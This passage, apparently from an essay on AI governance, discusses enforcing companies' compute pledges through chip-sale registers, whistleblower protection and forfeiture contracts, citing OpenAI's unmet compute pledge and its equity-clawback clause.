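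Regulators could check a company's reports against a register of chip sales and by spot inspections, and could protect staff who report violations. OpenAI's pledge shows why that protection matters. The public learned about the missing compute only because Kahn's sources spoke to him. They insisted on anonymity, some because they feared losing their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the equity of former employees who criticised it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing its paperwork.

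Forfeiture addresses both the monitoring and the penalty, provided that somebody can collect. A contract could give the outside laboratory the right to sue for the hours it was owed, so that a court could overrule the owner. The company could also keep enough chips for this purpose in another firm's data centre, under a contract requiring that firm to give the laboratory access once the auditor confirmed a shortfall. The laboratory could then start work without first winning a lawsuit.
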